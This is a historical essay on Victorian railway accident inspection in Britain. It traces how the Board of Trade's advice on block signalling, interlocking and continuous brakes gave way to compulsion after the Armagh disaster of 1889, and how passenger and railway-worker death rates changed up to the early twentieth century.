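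A stronger objection was that signalmen could make mistakes with any telegraph. Adams, the American regulator, used Clayton Tunnel to show the limits of precautions that depend on people. The Catskill Archive excerpt from his book also describes an accident in August 1873 on London's Metropolitan line, which had a fully developed block system. A flustered signalman reported a tunnel clear while a train was standing in it. So the block system reduced the risk of such a mistake without removing it, and Tyler had claimed no more than that.

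Tyler trusted that "the frightful lesson which they have experienced" would persuade the Brighton company to act, and that other companies would learn from it. According to SREmG, the company did not act on his recommendation at the time. In February 1863 Thomas Milner Gibson, the President of the Board of Trade, told the Commons that nothing in the previous year had made a new law on accidents advisable. According to Hansard, he cited a 48 per cent fall in deaths in passenger train accidents between 1861 and 1862. But the Clayton Tunnel accident had happened in 1861, so almost any ordinary year would have looked better.

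Eight years after the collision, the Board was still trying to persuade companies by circular to adopt the block system. According to Hansard, an MP complained in July 1869 that some companies had stopped enforcing a time interval between trains without replacing it with a distance interval. Parliament did not make the block system compulsory until 1889, 28 years after Clayton Tunnel.

### Abbots Ripton

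The Great Northern Railway already used the block system on its main line from London to the north, and had a good reputation for safety. On the evening of 21 January 1876, in a severe snowstorm, two express trains crashed at Abbots Ripton, near Huntingdon. The accident killed 13 passengers and injured 59 people.

The trouble began with a slow coal train heading south ahead of an express from Scotland. The signalman at Holme, nearly six miles north of Abbots Ripton, wanted to move the coal train into a siding so that the express could pass. He set his signals to danger, but at 6.21 the coal train ran past them. He told the stationmaster that the driver had disobeyed.

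The driver had seen a clear signal. To clear one of these signals, the signalman pulled a wire that drew the arm down into a slot in its post. When he released the wire, a counterweight raised the arm to danger. The arm would also rise if the wire broke, as Yolland had wanted on the Ballynahinch line in 1858. But that night snow and ice weighed down the arms and wires so much that the counterweights could not lift the arms fully. The red glasses therefore did not move in front of the lamps, which kept showing white. The signalmen could not see this through the snow.

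The express passed Holme 16 minutes after the coal train. The express driver saw white lights all the way from Peterborough, including at the signal box before Abbots Ripton, where the signalman had set his levers to danger. At 6.44 the express ran at 40 to 45 miles an hour into the coal train, which was still backing into a siding. Wreckage fell across the northbound track.

The signalman at Abbots Ripton set his signals to danger and began telegraphing Huntingdon for help. The Huntingdon signalman first refused the message because it did not start with the right code, then replied that he was busy. One of the trains keeping him busy was an express for Leeds. After eight minutes the Abbots Ripton signalman sent an emergency signal to the signal box between them, but the Leeds express had passed it seconds earlier. The express hit the wreckage, and most of the deaths probably happened in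 this second collision.

The Board ordered a formal court of inquiry the next day. The court heard evidence from 24 January to 17 February, and Tyler's report is dated 23 February, 33 days after the accident. It found that the signals, instead of warning the driver of the Scottish express, had ended up "luring him forward at full speed to the collision".

Some of the men who worked on the line told the court that snow sometimes held signals down, and that you could free a stuck signal arm by working it up and down. Senior managers said they knew of no such problem. The court seems to have believed the men, though it did not comment on the contradiction. No written instruction about the fault came to light, and not all the signalmen had heard of it. The Holme signalman's first explanation, that a driver had ignored his signals, was easier to believe for anyone who did not know that a signal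 could stick.

The court criticised individuals as well, including the Holme stationmaster and the Huntingdon signalman, but most of its recommendations were about equipment and working methods. It wanted signals that worked in snow and showed the signalman when they had failed, telegraphs for messages in every signal box, and hand lamps to back up the signals in bad weather. It also wanted companies to slow their trains and cancel the less important ones in very severe storms. *Abbots Ripton* (Pullin, 2026) counts the pressure to keep to the timetable among the causes, because the Leeds express was trying to stay on schedule despite the weather.

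The most lasting change was to the normal position of signals. The Great Northern had kept its signals at clear except when protecting a train or an obstruction, so an arm might stay down in its slot for a long time, gathering snow, and stick without anyone noticing. The court recommended keeping signals at danger and clearing them only for a train, and British railways adopted this practice. An arm that stuck in its normal position would then stop a train that could safely have gone on, and the signalman would soon hear about it. The Great Northern also introduced a signal that pivoted in the middle of the arm, so that snow on both sides would balance.

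Changes to brakes took much longer. Trials after the accident showed that an express with hand brakes needed between 800 and 1,150 yards to stop from 40 to 45 miles an hour. The fireman of the coal train had put detonators, small explosive warning charges, on the northbound track about half a mile (880 yards) before Abbots Ripton. The driver of the Leeds express heard them and tried to stop, but could not do so in time. With continuous brakes as good as the Royal Commission had called for after the Newark trials, the train could probably have stopped hundreds of yards short of the wreckage.

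Companies objected that continuous brakes were expensive and unreliable, and that drivers would rely on them to go faster. In 1878 Parliament made the companies report how much of their passenger stock had the brakes, but it did not require them to fit any until 1889, 13 years after the accident. Pullin quotes the railway historian Tom Rolt's judgement that Abbots Ripton "had a permanent influence on railway practice". That is fair for the signals, but less so for the brakes, which might have saved most of the dead.

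### The coroner's jury

A fatal accident led to two investigations, the inspector's and the coroner's. The inquest usually took place within days, often in a pub, and the jury had to see the bodies. According to Transport Policing History, the bodies from the Howden accident had to be returned to the railway for the viewing because the pub was in another coroner's district.

Juries often looked no further than the man nearest the accident, as at Harrow in 1840. An inspector complained in 1870 that inquests were "singularly ill calculated to ascertain the real causes" of railway accidents, and that they could help a company hide its mismanagement. A signalman or driver might then face a trial for manslaughter, as happened after the collision at Walton Junction in 1867.

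The jury at Abbots Ripton wrongly concluded that the block system had failed in an emergency. The court of inquiry rejected this. The signalmen had known which sections were occupied and had set their levers to danger, but the signals had shown drivers clear. A company that accepted the jury's conclusion might have lost confidence in the block system and left its signals unchanged.

Some juries did look beyond the worker closest to the accident. The Howden jury blamed "great and inexcusable negligence" in packing the casting and imposed a deodand of 50 guineas, an old form of penalty on the object that had caused a death. It added that the sum was too small to express its indignation. Parliament abolished deodands in 1846, strongly encouraged by the railway companies. The Clayton Tunnel inquest lasted nine days, and the jury cleared both signalmen of negligence. It blamed Charles Legg, the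 assistant stationmaster who had sent the trains out too close together, but the manslaughter case against him failed at Lewes.

The Spectator had taken a similar view within a week of the collision, blaming the company for squeezing excursion trains between the regular ones and treating the signal failure as secondary. Tyler sat through the inquest and praised the coroner's work. His own report went further because he asked what would have stopped Brown's mistake from killing anyone, and compared the tunnel's equipment with better equipment on other lines. He knew those lines from his inspections, which gave him experience that a local jury lacked.

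The inspectors were not against punishing staff. In its report of February 1842, excerpted on The Peel Web, the Board's railway department attributed a reduction in serious accidents caused by engine drivers' misconduct partly to prosecutions, and partly to more experience and the companies' efforts to find better drivers.

### Who could read the reports?

In the early years, inquests had the clear advantage that people could read about them in the newspapers almost at once. An inspector reported to the Board, and in the 1840s the public saw his findings only when the Board included them in its returns to Parliament, as it did with Smith's report on Howden. The company that had the accident received its own copy, but other companies might have to wait for the next return to learn from the report.

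The reports survive in an unbroken series from 1853. The National Archives' *Board of Trade Railway Department and Ministry of Transport* describes accident reports presented to Parliament between 1853 and 1975, many of them with statements from passengers and railway workers. A manager on another line could therefore read the evidence as well as the conclusion. Tyler also included a table with his Clayton Tunnel report that listed, by cause, the collisions inspectors had investigated between 1855 and 1860.

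The 1871 Act allowed the Board to publish reports without waiting for a return to Parliament. Ministers still laid important reports before MPs, who could use them to ask why nothing had changed. In July 1875 an MP asked about Bedford, where two companies' lines crossed on the level. There had been a train accident there in March, and the county's grand jury had since called the crossing dangerous. According to Hansard, Adderley replied that Tyler's report was already before Parliament and recommended interlocking the points and signals. The companies were still using signalling arrangements dating from the railway's opening.

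## Why did advice give way to compulsion in 1889?

Inspecting officers disagreed about whether the Board of Trade should be able to enforce their advice. The best case for enforcement came from Walton Junction, just south of Warrington, where a line to Chester left the London & North Western's main line to London. After a fatal accident there in 1862, Captain Tyler urged the company to improve the junction, but it changed nothing. On 29 June 1867 a pointsman turned a coal train onto the Chester line and failed to set the points back. The driver of a passenger train for London saw the coal train ahead but kept up his speed, expecting the line to be clear when he got there. The points sent his train after the coal train, and the collision killed eight people and injured 33.

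Interlocking would have held the main-line signal at danger until the pointsman moved the points. According to Hansard, an MP told the Commons that, in Colonel Yolland's opinion, the collision could not have happened if the company had followed Tyler's advice, unless the driver had disobeyed a signal. The inquest jury blamed the pointsman, John Rowson, but also asked the company for a new system of points and signals. Rowson was then charged with manslaughter.

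### Yolland against Tyler

Yolland wrote in his accident report that the Board had "no control whatever" over a railway once it had opened. Nobody seemed to be responsible for ignoring Tyler's recommendations. The only person facing punishment was a signalman with thirty years' service who had thought he was doing his duty. Spending a small sum on the junction would have prevented his mistake and saved the company the very large sum it now owed in compensation. Yolland doubted whether the Board should go on holding inquiries if they could have so little effect.

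His argument is hard to rebut in a case like Walton Junction, where proper protection required no new invention and the Board could have insisted on it if the junction had been new. Enforcing recommendations after accidents would not have needed a large department either, because an inspector had already visited the site and worked out the remedy.

Tyler agreed with the government that the Board should not have the power to compel companies to make changes, even though the company had ignored his advice. The companies alone were responsible for passengers' safety, and he thought compulsion would make this less clear. If the Board had ordered interlocking at Walton Junction but not at a similar junction ten miles away, and an accident had then happened at the second junction, the company could have said that the inspectors knew about the danger and had not asked for a change. Managers, who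 knew their lines far better than any inspector, might also take less care, as Chamberlain later argued about bridges.

According to Hansard, Stephen Cave, the Board's vice-president, told MPs in July 1867 that a company's responsibility was "most seriously increased" if an accident followed its deliberate neglect of a recommendation. He said a jury could hardly overlook the neglect, and might one day return a verdict of manslaughter against the managers as well as their staff. On this view, companies already faced a legal risk if they ignored an inspector's advice, even though the Board could not order them to follow it.

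Tyler and Cave's argument held if companies suffered enough from ignoring advice to change their minds. Walton Junction was evidence against it, since the London & North Western had already had one fatal accident there and had still not spent the money.

### What moved the companies

Compensation gave companies a reason to follow the inspectors' advice, but managers had to decide before they knew where accidents would happen. They would have to pay for interlocking at every junction, but pay damages only at the few where trains collided. A company that considered only money could reasonably put off the work, even if the bill for a collision was many times the cost of preventing it.

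Embarrassment sometimes changed a company's practices faster. In April 1866 a collision at Caterham Junction, on the London, Brighton & South Coast Railway, killed three people. Yolland blamed the practice of starting trains by hand signals. Within a month, according to Hansard, the President of the Board of Trade told MPs that the company was giving it up. The same company had resisted the block system after the Clayton Tunnel accident. By the 1880s it had a good reputation for safety, and in about 1887 it published a list of occasions when its automatic brakes had prevented serious accidents, evidently because its managers thought safety equipment was worth advertising.

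Parliament tried to encourage this by making companies publish what they had done. The returns covered accidents under the 1871 Act, block working and interlocking under an Act of 1873, and continuous brakes under an Act of 1878. Hansard's *Bill 97 second reading* records an MP calling these returns "the method of publicity". Newspapers and MPs could use them to compare companies, and a manager could no longer claim that a device was impractical if a neighbouring line used it every day.

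Meanwhile a Royal Commission on Railway Accidents, which sat from 1874 to 1877, examined their causes and whether new laws could remove them. The commission got measured stopping distances from the Newark trials, but the Board went on using persuasion. It sent questions about brakes to English and Scottish companies in April 1877. On 30 August it sent every company a circular setting out the conditions a brake should meet, saying there was no reason for further delay.

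The Board was running out of ways to persuade the railway companies. Hansard records that in June 1879 an MP named Baxter proposed requiring continuous brakes on all passenger vehicles within a reasonable time, and supported the proposal with an analysis of six years of accidents. When another MP asked the government to publicise its conditions more widely, a minister replied that all the Board's papers on brakes had just gone to Parliament and "we hardly know how to give more publicity". Hansard also records that the Board was thinking of drawing the companies' attention to the debate.

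### What held them back

By 1880 the advice about brakes was two decades old. Around 1860 Tyler investigated a collision near Manchester in which a train hit some goods wagons at 10 or 12 miles an hour, although the brakes on the engine and van had been slowing it for half a mile. He told the Board of Trade that a good system of continuous brakes, working on three vehicles instead of one, would easily have stopped the train in time. In August 1880 a train derailed at Wennington, in Lancashire, killing eight people. The inspector complained that the Midland Railway was only then fitting continuous brakes, and that most of the principal companies had "resisted the efforts of the Board of Trade".

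Cost was the obvious obstacle, since a continuous brake was of limited use until a company had fitted it to most of its carriages. Choosing a brake was also risky while designs were still competing. The Westinghouse brake used compressed air and its main rival used a vacuum, so the brakes on a carriage equipped for one would not work on a train that used the other. If a company chose early, its neighbours might choose differently, causing trouble wherever carriages ran through from one line to the next. In its 1877 circular, the Board called for "united action" but would not choose between the designs.

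Engineers disagreed about the automatic principle too. A burst hose stops a train with automatic brakes, perhaps in an awkward place, while a train with non-automatic brakes keeps running but loses its continuous brake. In *Railway Brakes*, an engineers' discussion from about 1887, a speaker pointed to 352 cases, apparently of burst hoses, in the Board's return for the second half of 1886. Another engineer in the same dispute complained that some of the men supplying the figures were reporting on their own inventions. So the returns were useful for showing which companies had brakes, but were weaker evidence about which brakes were best.

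Companies also disliked officials telling them how to run trains, and some did not reply. Irish companies did not belong to the Railway Companies' Association, and the Board had left them out of its questions in April 1877. They did receive the August circular, but according to Hansard only one had answered it by March 1878.

### How far persuasion had got

In June 1889 Francis Channing, an MP who campaigned for railway safety, put brake figures to the President of the Board of Trade, Sir Michael Hicks Beach. Hicks Beach confirmed them in Hansard, apart from a mix-up between two Irish companies. The figures show how much of their passenger stock railway companies had equipped in the twelve years since the circular, without being legally ordered to.

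| Railways, June 1889 | No continuous brake | Continuous brake below the Board's standard | Brake meeting the standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| England | 18% of vehicles | 22% | 60% |
| Scotland | 40% | All equipped vehicles on the Highland Railway | Less than 60% |
| Ireland's four principal companies | Not stated | The usual type of brake on all four | One engine and six vehicles |

Persuasion and the companies' own interests had therefore achieved a good deal in England and almost nothing in Ireland. Lower profits may explain some of the gap. By Galton's averages for 1858, an Irish line made less than half as much profit per mile as an English one.

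Block working varied in the same way. Warburton notes that many companies had adopted the block system, interlocking and continuous brakes by 1889, though not always on all their lines. The Great Northern Railway of Ireland was one of the furthest behind. According to Hansard, it worked only 23 of its 518 miles on the block system and had no engine or carriage with a brake that met the Board's standard.

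### Armagh, 12 June 1889

That company agreed to take a Sunday school excursion from Armagh to the seaside at Warrenpoint. Major-General Hutchinson, who had inspected the Tay Bridge, investigated the train disaster that followed. Sinton Family Trees' *Armagh Train Disaster on 12th June 1889* (2002) reproduces his report.

A foreman at Dundalk, where the company kept its engines, made the arrangements the day before because both senior locomotive officials were away. He expected 13 vehicles and chose an engine with little power to spare. The driver, Thomas McGrath, had been driving for two years and had worked on the Armagh line only as a fireman.

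About 940 people turned up, roughly two-thirds of them children, and the train grew to 15 vehicles. McGrath objected, and by his account the stationmaster replied that other drivers did not grumble about taking an excursion. James Elliott, a chief clerk in charge of the train, arranged for the engine of the next train to push the excursion up the hill out of Armagh. McGrath then said he could manage, and Elliott cancelled the help.

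The train left at 10.15 and began a climb of just over three miles, most of it at a gradient of 1 in 75. At 10.33 it stopped about 200 yards short of the top.

The train had a continuous brake, but not an automatic one. The engine applied the brake by sucking air out of a pipe running the length of the train, and letting air back in released it.

Elliott decided to save time by splitting the train. The engine would take the first five vehicles to a siding at Hamilton's Bawn, about a mile and a half ahead, and come back for the other ten. William Moorhead, a porter acting as guard, put a stone behind a wheel of the sixth vehicle and disconnected the brake pipe. Disconnecting the pipe released the continuous brake on the rear ten vehicles, leaving them held only by a hand brake in the last one and some stones under the wheels.

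As McGrath tried to start, his part of the train slipped back 12 to 18 inches and bumped the sixth vehicle over its stone. Nine vehicles then rolled back against the last one and crushed the stones behind its wheels. The guard at the rear, Thomas Henry, was on the ground putting down more stones. He climbed back in and tried to tighten the hand brake with the help of two passengers, but could not turn it any further. The carriages gathered speed. Many or all had their doors locked on both sides.

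The regular train to Newry had left Armagh at about 10.38, more than 20 minutes behind the excursion, though the company's rule required only ten. Its crew first saw the carriages coming towards them about 500 yards away. The driver slowed from about 25 miles an hour to five, but the runaway carriages hit his engine at about 40. They had run a mile and a half, and the collision happened on an embankment 46 feet high.

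Hutchinson counted 78 dead, including 22 children aged 15 or under, and 260 injured passengers in the excursion train. The present regulator, the Office of Rail and Road (ORR), gives 80 deaths. Hutchinson's figure covered deaths "up to the present time" (8 July), so the other two people may have died of their injuries later.

### Which remedy would have stopped it?

An automatic brake would have prevented the accident. When Moorhead disconnected the pipe, the brakes on the ten vehicles would have stayed on or come on at once, and Hutchinson concluded that no bump from the front of the train could then have moved the vehicles. It would not have mattered whether Henry had tightened his hand brake or the stones held.

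The block system would have helped later, by keeping the regular train at Armagh until the excursion had cleared the section. The runaways would still have come down the hill. Hutchinson thought they had probably reached their top speed, about 40 miles an hour, by the time of the collision. At a steady speed on a gradient of 1 in 75, the resistance to motion equals about one seventy-fifth of the vehicles' weight. If that resistance had stayed the same, the gentler slope lower down and then 400 yards of level track would have slowed the runaways to about 32 miles an hour before they reached an engine standing at the platform. The two trains met at a combined speed of 45 miles an hour. Since collision energy rises with the square of the speed, the block system would have roughly halved the energy. Many people would probably still have been hurt, but Hutchinson was right to expect a much less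 serious accident.

Interlocking played no part in causing the accident. The remaining safeguards depended on people following the rules. Hutchinson repeated the climb with the same engine, a similar train and an experienced driver, and the train reached the top without difficulty. He also found that the hand brake in a similar rear carriage could hold ten vehicles even when the front of the train bumped them. So at Armagh, either Henry had not applied the brake fully or a passenger in his crowded compartment had meddled with it after he got out.

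Under the company's rules, a guard with a heavy train had to stay in his van until he was sure the brake would hold, and the train could not move until he was back. Elliott ignored both rules. His plan would not have saved much time, because the regular train could have pushed the excursion over the summit and reached Hamilton's Bawn about as soon. Another rule required a guard to go back 1,200 yards to stop any following train, but that would not have prevented this collision, which happened about 1,400 yards further down the hill.

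Hutchinson held Elliott most responsible for the immediate cause. The inquest jury found six people negligent, including the staff at Dundalk who had chosen the engine, but nobody in the company's senior management. Elliott was tried in Dublin in August, but the jury could not agree on a verdict. A second jury acquitted him in October, and the prosecutors dropped the other cases.

Those verdicts bear on Cave's argument, because this company had ignored a direct warning. In 1878 Hutchinson investigated another collision on the Great Northern of Ireland, between two parts of a train that had separated. He told the company that an automatic brake would have prevented it. The company's secretary replied that it was only trying out the simple vacuum brake and had not made a final choice. Hicks Beach confirmed to MPs in July 1889 that the company had kept the simple vacuum brake ever since and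 that the excursion train had used it. If juries were ever going to punish managers for neglecting a recommendation, as Cave had suggested in 1867, they would have done so here, but the most senior man to stand trial was a clerk.

### From the accident to the Act

Hicks Beach at first told MPs that he could not say whether an automatic brake would have made a difference, but he promised to consider a bill if Hutchinson's report supported one. The report did, and it also raised the question of making the block system compulsory on old lines.

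The government's first bill went well beyond Armagh, covering the block system, safer couplings for wagons, and bridges in place of some level crossings. On 23 July, according to Hansard, Hicks Beach reported "very large and persistent opposition". The session was nearly over, so a few determined opponents could have defeated the bill by delaying it. He withdrew it and brought in a shorter one a week later.

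The coupling clause was the main loss. Railway workers had to step between wagons to join them, and every year the buffers crushed some of them to death. One MP said in Hansard that the opposition came less from the railway companies than from owners of private wagons, who would have had to change their equipment. Channing tried to restore a version of the clause in committee, but Hicks Beach refused, according to Hansard. A disaster to a trainload of children had made passengers' safety urgent, but workers died one at a time, and their protection was delayed. Parliament did not give the Board power to make rules to reduce the dangers of railway work until 1900, as Warburton explains.

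Hicks Beach argued for the shorter bill using the inspectors' findings on other accidents as well as Armagh. Of 16 accidents at sidings in 1888, the inspectors attributed three to the lack of proper block working and two to the lack of an efficient continuous brake. Another collision that year was due to poor interlocking. This is why the Act also covered interlocking, which had nothing to do with Armagh.

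John Brunner, a Liberal MP, warned in the same debate against letting officials choose the design of carriages, couplings and brakes. He thought passengers and staff would be safer in the long run if Parliament left these choices to "those who understand them best", and he wanted public opinion to keep pressure on managers. His objection was fair against a law naming one design, because railways might be stuck with it after engineers found a better one. The bill avoided most of this problem by specifying what a brake had to do. Lord Balfour told the House of Lords, according to Hansard, that any brake meeting the conditions would be sufficient, and that several already in regular use met them.

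He also said that a very large number of carriages already had continuous brakes but some companies were "backward". Compulsion was easier in 1889 than it would have been in 1867 partly because several companies had proved the equipment in daily use, and those that already had it stood to lose little from an order. The Armagh report then gave the government evidence of a disaster that the recommended brake would almost certainly have prevented. The bill became law on 30 August, 79 days after the accident and exactly twelve years after the brake circular.

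### What the Board could now order

The *Regulation of Railways Act 1889* did not itself require any company to install anything. It let the Board order a company, by a set date, to adopt the block system on its passenger lines, to interlock their points and signals, and to use continuous brakes on all trains carrying passengers. The brakes had to meet five conditions:

- They had to act instantly, and both the driver and the guards had to be able to apply them.
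- They had to apply themselves if the connection along the train failed.
- They had to be capable of working on every vehicle in the train, including any that did not carry passengers.
- The company had to use them regularly in daily working.
- The materials had to be durable and easy to maintain.

The second condition ruled out the brake at Armagh.

The Board could allow exceptions or modifications in an order. It had to consider how much traffic a line carried and what kind, so a quiet branch might get easier terms than a busy main line. It also had to hear the company first. If a company disobeyed, the Board could apply to the Railway and Canal Commission, a court for railway disputes, which could command the company to comply.

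Parliament dealt with the cost by letting companies borrow. A company under an order could issue debentures (secured loans) for the capital cost that the Board certified, at up to 5 per cent interest. The new lenders could rank equally with the company's existing debenture holders or ahead of them. The Earl of Morley called this "a very strong, and possibly a necessary power", and assumed that only very poor and small railways would need it.

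The Act also made companies report when staff whose work affected safety were on duty for longer than a threshold set by the Board. It did not limit working hours, so on this subject Parliament was still relying on publicity.

The historian Jack Simmons wrote that the companies complied "with an ill grace and some shuffling". Even the company responsible for Armagh had plenty of time. In August 1890, more than a year after the accident, it had promised to install suitable brakes but the Board had still not made the order, according to Hansard. The order gave the company 18 months from 20 November 1890 to complete the block system, interlocking and brakes. Hansard records Hicks Beach confirming in June 1891 that the deadline was May 1892. That was almost three years after the accident, and about fourteen years after Hutchinson had first told the company that it needed an automatic brake.

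## Did railways become safer, and was inspection the cause?

Rail travel in Britain became much safer between 1840 and 1914. By the best available figures, which are rough for the early years, a passenger setting out in about 1900 was some 45 times less likely to die in a train accident than one in the 1840s. Most of the improvement came before 1889, when the Board of Trade could only advise companies about lines already open. Railway work stayed dangerous for longer, and the inspectors gave it little attention until the 1890s.

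### Passenger deaths

The Board of Trade separated passengers who died "from causes beyond their own control", nearly all of them in train accidents, from those whose deaths it blamed on their own carelessness, such as people who fell while getting off a moving train. Wellingborough & Kettering News' *The Railway Death-Rate* reported that 118 passengers died on the railways in 1890, but only 18 of them in accidents for which they were in no way responsible. Signals and brakes mainly affected train accidents, so deaths in those accidents are the ones to count when judging the inspectors' advice.

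A death rate also needs a number of journeys. William Farr, the statistician who set up the routine recording of causes of death, worked out the risk for 1866–68, and an article from the Royal Statistical Society (2013) gives his figures. The companies reported 105 passenger deaths in the three years, or 35 a year. In 1867 passengers made 250,598,982 journeys on ordinary tickets. Another 84,418 people held season tickets, and nobody counted their journeys. When Farr priced an insurance scheme for travellers, he assumed 600 journeys a year. On that assumption, the total was

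250,598,982 + (84,418 × 600) ≈ 301 million journeys,

and the death rate was

35 ÷ 301 million ≈ 0.12 per million journeys.

That is one death in about 8.6 million journeys, which agrees with Farr's odds of more than 8 million to one. Without the season tickets, the rate would be 0.14 per million. Farr also thought the risk had fallen fivefold since the 1840s, which implies a rate of about 0.6 per million then.

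For later years, *Railway Statistics* (Farnworth, 2024) reproduces figures that J. Holt Schooling published in The Railway Magazine in 1903. The Spectator's review of a book on railway safety (1909) gives figures for 1907 and 1908. The rate for 1890 below assumes that traffic grew steadily between Schooling's two periods.

| Period | Passengers killed | Deaths per million journeys | One death in |
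|---|---|---|---|
| 1840s | Not stated | About 0.6 | 1.7 million journeys |
| 1866–68 | 35 a year | 0.12 | 8.6 million |
| 1877–81 | About 32 a year | 0.056 | 17.9 million |
| 1890 | 18 | About 0.02 | 48 million |
| 1897–1901 | About 15 a year | 0.013 | 75.6 million |
| 1907 | 18 | 0.014 | 70 million |
| 1908 | None | 0 | No deaths |

These figures cover scattered years, not complete decades, and their definitions may not match exactly. If some of Farr's 105 deaths were caused by the passengers' own carelessness, the fall after 1868 was less steep than it looks.

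One accident greatly raised the rate for 1877–81. Schooling's figures imply about 162 deaths in those five years, and the Tay Bridge disaster killed 75 people, including the crew, by Warburton's count. Without that disaster, the rate would have been about one in 33 million, and the improvement over the next twenty years would have been a little over twofold instead of more than fourfold.

Injuries are a useful check because the Tay Bridge disaster killed everyone on the train and so added nothing to the injury count. On Schooling's totals, injuries fell by nearly two thirds, from 1.5 per million journeys to 0.54. (Farnworth's text gives a smaller improvement that does not match the totals.) The disaster should not be ignored altogether, because an inspecting officer had approved the bridge. But a single accident in a gale can nearly double a five-year death rate, so small changes in the rate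 are weak evidence of whether a policy worked.

Collisions show the same trend over a longer period. According to Hansard (1913), collisions involving passenger trains killed 12 passengers and injured 970 in 1875, compared with two killed and 456 injured in 1912. Passenger traffic nearly doubled between Schooling's two periods alone, so a passenger's risk of being injured in a collision must have fallen by about three-quarters or more.

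All these rates depend on what the companies reported. Farr counted 797 railway deaths of all kinds in 1868 from death certificates, while the Board of Trade's return, based on company reports, showed about 150. A company could hardly hide a train accident, so most of the missing deaths were probably those of workers and trespassers. But Farr suspected that companies also left out people who died some weeks after being hurt, which would make the passenger rates somewhat too low.

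### Worker deaths

Galton counted 102,117 people working on open lines in June 1856. Companies reported 142 worker deaths that year, or about one for every 720 workers. A season-ticket holder making 600 journeys a year in the late 1860s ran a risk of about one in 14,000. Working on the railway was therefore roughly 20 times as dangerous as commuting on it, even before counting deaths that companies did not report.

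Few of these workers died in the kind of accident that inspectors investigated. Of the 142 deaths in the Board of Trade's breakdown for 1856, 25 were in accidents to trains. Another 45 workers died while crossing or standing on the line, 26 while getting on or off moving trains or falling from them, and 12 while coupling or uncoupling moving vehicles. The companies blamed 112 of the 142 deaths on the workers' own misconduct or lack of caution.

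Galton, who wrote the Board's report, thought the equipment was partly to blame. To stop buffers crushing staff, he suggested a single central coupling, like those on American railways, or a coupling that connected automatically, but said that altering so many vehicles would be very expensive and difficult. So the Board knew of the danger and a possible remedy by February 1857, 32 years before Hicks Beach dropped the coupling clause from his bill.

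Inspection did little for railway workers' safety, for several reasons. Esbester (2006), in *No Good Reason for the Government to Interfere*, points out that no Act between 1825 and 1893 dealt specifically with it. The companies had many allies in Parliament, refused to recognise trade unions and promised to make improvements voluntarily. Court decisions largely prevented injured workers from claiming compensation, on the theory that men who could expect no money would be more careful. The few inspecting officers could not have investigated every death even if they had wanted to.

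Officials also tended to agree with the companies about what caused staff casualties. According to Esbester, the companies attributed over 95 per cent of these casualties to carelessness between 1900 and 1939, and government investigators attributed about 90 per cent to it. An inspector who accepted that a man had died because he failed to look out for a train could recommend little except more care, and was less likely to ask why the man had to work among moving trains.

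Pressure grew in the 1890s as unions gained members and companies lost seats in Parliament. The state began to regulate working hours in 1893 and appointed two sub-inspectors to investigate staff accidents. Hansard records that 148 workers died in accidents with moving vehicles, excluding train accidents, between the time the sub-inspectors started and March 1895. Some inspecting officers still doubted that they should have more power. Marindin, who had inspected the Forth Bridge, told a Royal Commission in 1899 that giving inspectors more power would take responsibility away from the companies. Tyler had made the same argument about junctions thirty years earlier.

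### What the 1900 Act changed

The Railway Employment (Prevention of Accidents) Act 1900 let the Board make general rules or give specific orders to protect railway workers. The Board could now order changes to everyday work on lines already open, which its passenger safety powers had not covered. It could also appoint assistant inspecting officers, who investigated the more serious staff accidents.

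Warburton lists twelve subjects that the Act and its amendments covered, including lighting places where men shunted wagons after dark, covering signal wires that people could trip over, protecting men repairing the track, and putting brake levers on both sides of wagons. If the lever was on only one side, a shunter might have to cross in front of moving wagons to reach it.

The Board was slow to use these powers. It did not make rules on brake levers until 1911, and then gave owners of more than 20,000 vehicles up to twenty years to comply. According to Esbester, the companies kept getting extensions until the government suspended the rules in 1939. In 1906 the Board set up a committee to test safety equipment, with one member each from its railway department, the unions and the companies. After six meetings the committee concluded that fitting automatic couplings to existing wagons was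 impracticable. As in 1889, collieries and other private owners of wagons did not want to pay for the change, and the railway companies could not force them to.

Deaths among railway workers fell after 1899, when companies reported 582. World Socialist Movement's *A Board of Trade return* gives 483 deaths for 1906, of which 438 occurred in the movement of trains and vehicles and 45 elsewhere on railway premises. By Warburton's figures, 372 of 766,381 staff died in 1920. The death rate was 1.4 per thousand in 1856, a little over one per thousand in 1899, when the companies had roughly half a million staff, and about 0.5 per thousand in 1920. The reported rate therefore fell slowly for more than forty years and then roughly halved in about twenty.

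Changes in reporting make figures for the earlier years hard to interpret. Esbester notes that some companies made no returns at all under the 1840 Act, and that the 1871 Act was meant to make them include staff. The total of 142 for 1856 is therefore probably too low, and the true death rate may have fallen further by 1899 than the reported one. Injury figures are even less reliable, because the government tightened the definition of an accident in 1895 and again in 1906. By 1914, according to Hansard (1914), an injury counted if it kept a railway worker off work for a single day. Coverage can also change without notice. In Warburton's table, staff deaths drop from 181 in 1926 to three in 1932, evidently because the later figures cover only train accidents.

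We cannot credit the 1900 Act with all of the fall in deaths after 1899, because railway companies gained another incentive to protect their workers at almost the same time. From 1897 the law gave injured workers automatic compensation, so dangerous working practices cost the companies money whether or not the Board had made a rule about them. In 1898, before the change affected its accounts, the Great Western paid just under £8,600 to injured passengers and staff together. In 1913 it paid just under £32,000 to staff alone, about six times what it paid to passengers.

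The companies preferred to credit their own "Safety Movement", a campaign of pictures, booklets and later films that taught staff to work safely. The campaign began only in 1913, so it cannot explain the early part of the fall. Esbester sees it as an attempt to prevent new laws without paying for expensive equipment. Officials liked it, and the Ministry of Transport was promoting it by the 1920s. Inspectors' reports covered only about 3 per cent of staff accidents between 1900 and 1939, according to *I heard the sound of the train* in Who Do You Think You Are? Magazine.

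### What made passengers safer?

In 1842 the Board's officers first claimed credit for saving passengers, attributing the early drop in collisions between trains on the same line largely to their own advice. The Railway Times reported that they thought the drop, from 17 to five, was too great to be chance. They were right, because if collisions had been equally likely throughout, such an uneven split would have happened less than once in a hundred times. But the companies and their drivers were also gaining experience, and figures like these cannot show how much of the drop was due to that experience and how much to the inspectors' advice.

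The death rate fell fivefold between the 1840s and the late 1860s, before the 1871 Act and before most lines had the block system, so neither can have caused that fall. Excluding the Tay Bridge disaster, the rate fell by another three-quarters by about 1880, while the Board was still relying on advice and publicity. It then slightly more than halved over the next twenty years, which included the 1889 Act. Compulsion therefore came too late to be the main cause of the long decline, though it may have helped to keep the rate falling once companies had made the easier improvements.

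Better track probably explains part of the early gain. Galton wrote in his report for 1856 that really defective track had caused none of the year's accidents. He credited the engineers, who had started joining rails end to end with bolted plates called fishplates. But fishplated track could still cause an accident if neglected. Near Sherburn, fishplated rails expanded in the sun and shifted because they had too little ballast around them, and a train ran off the line.

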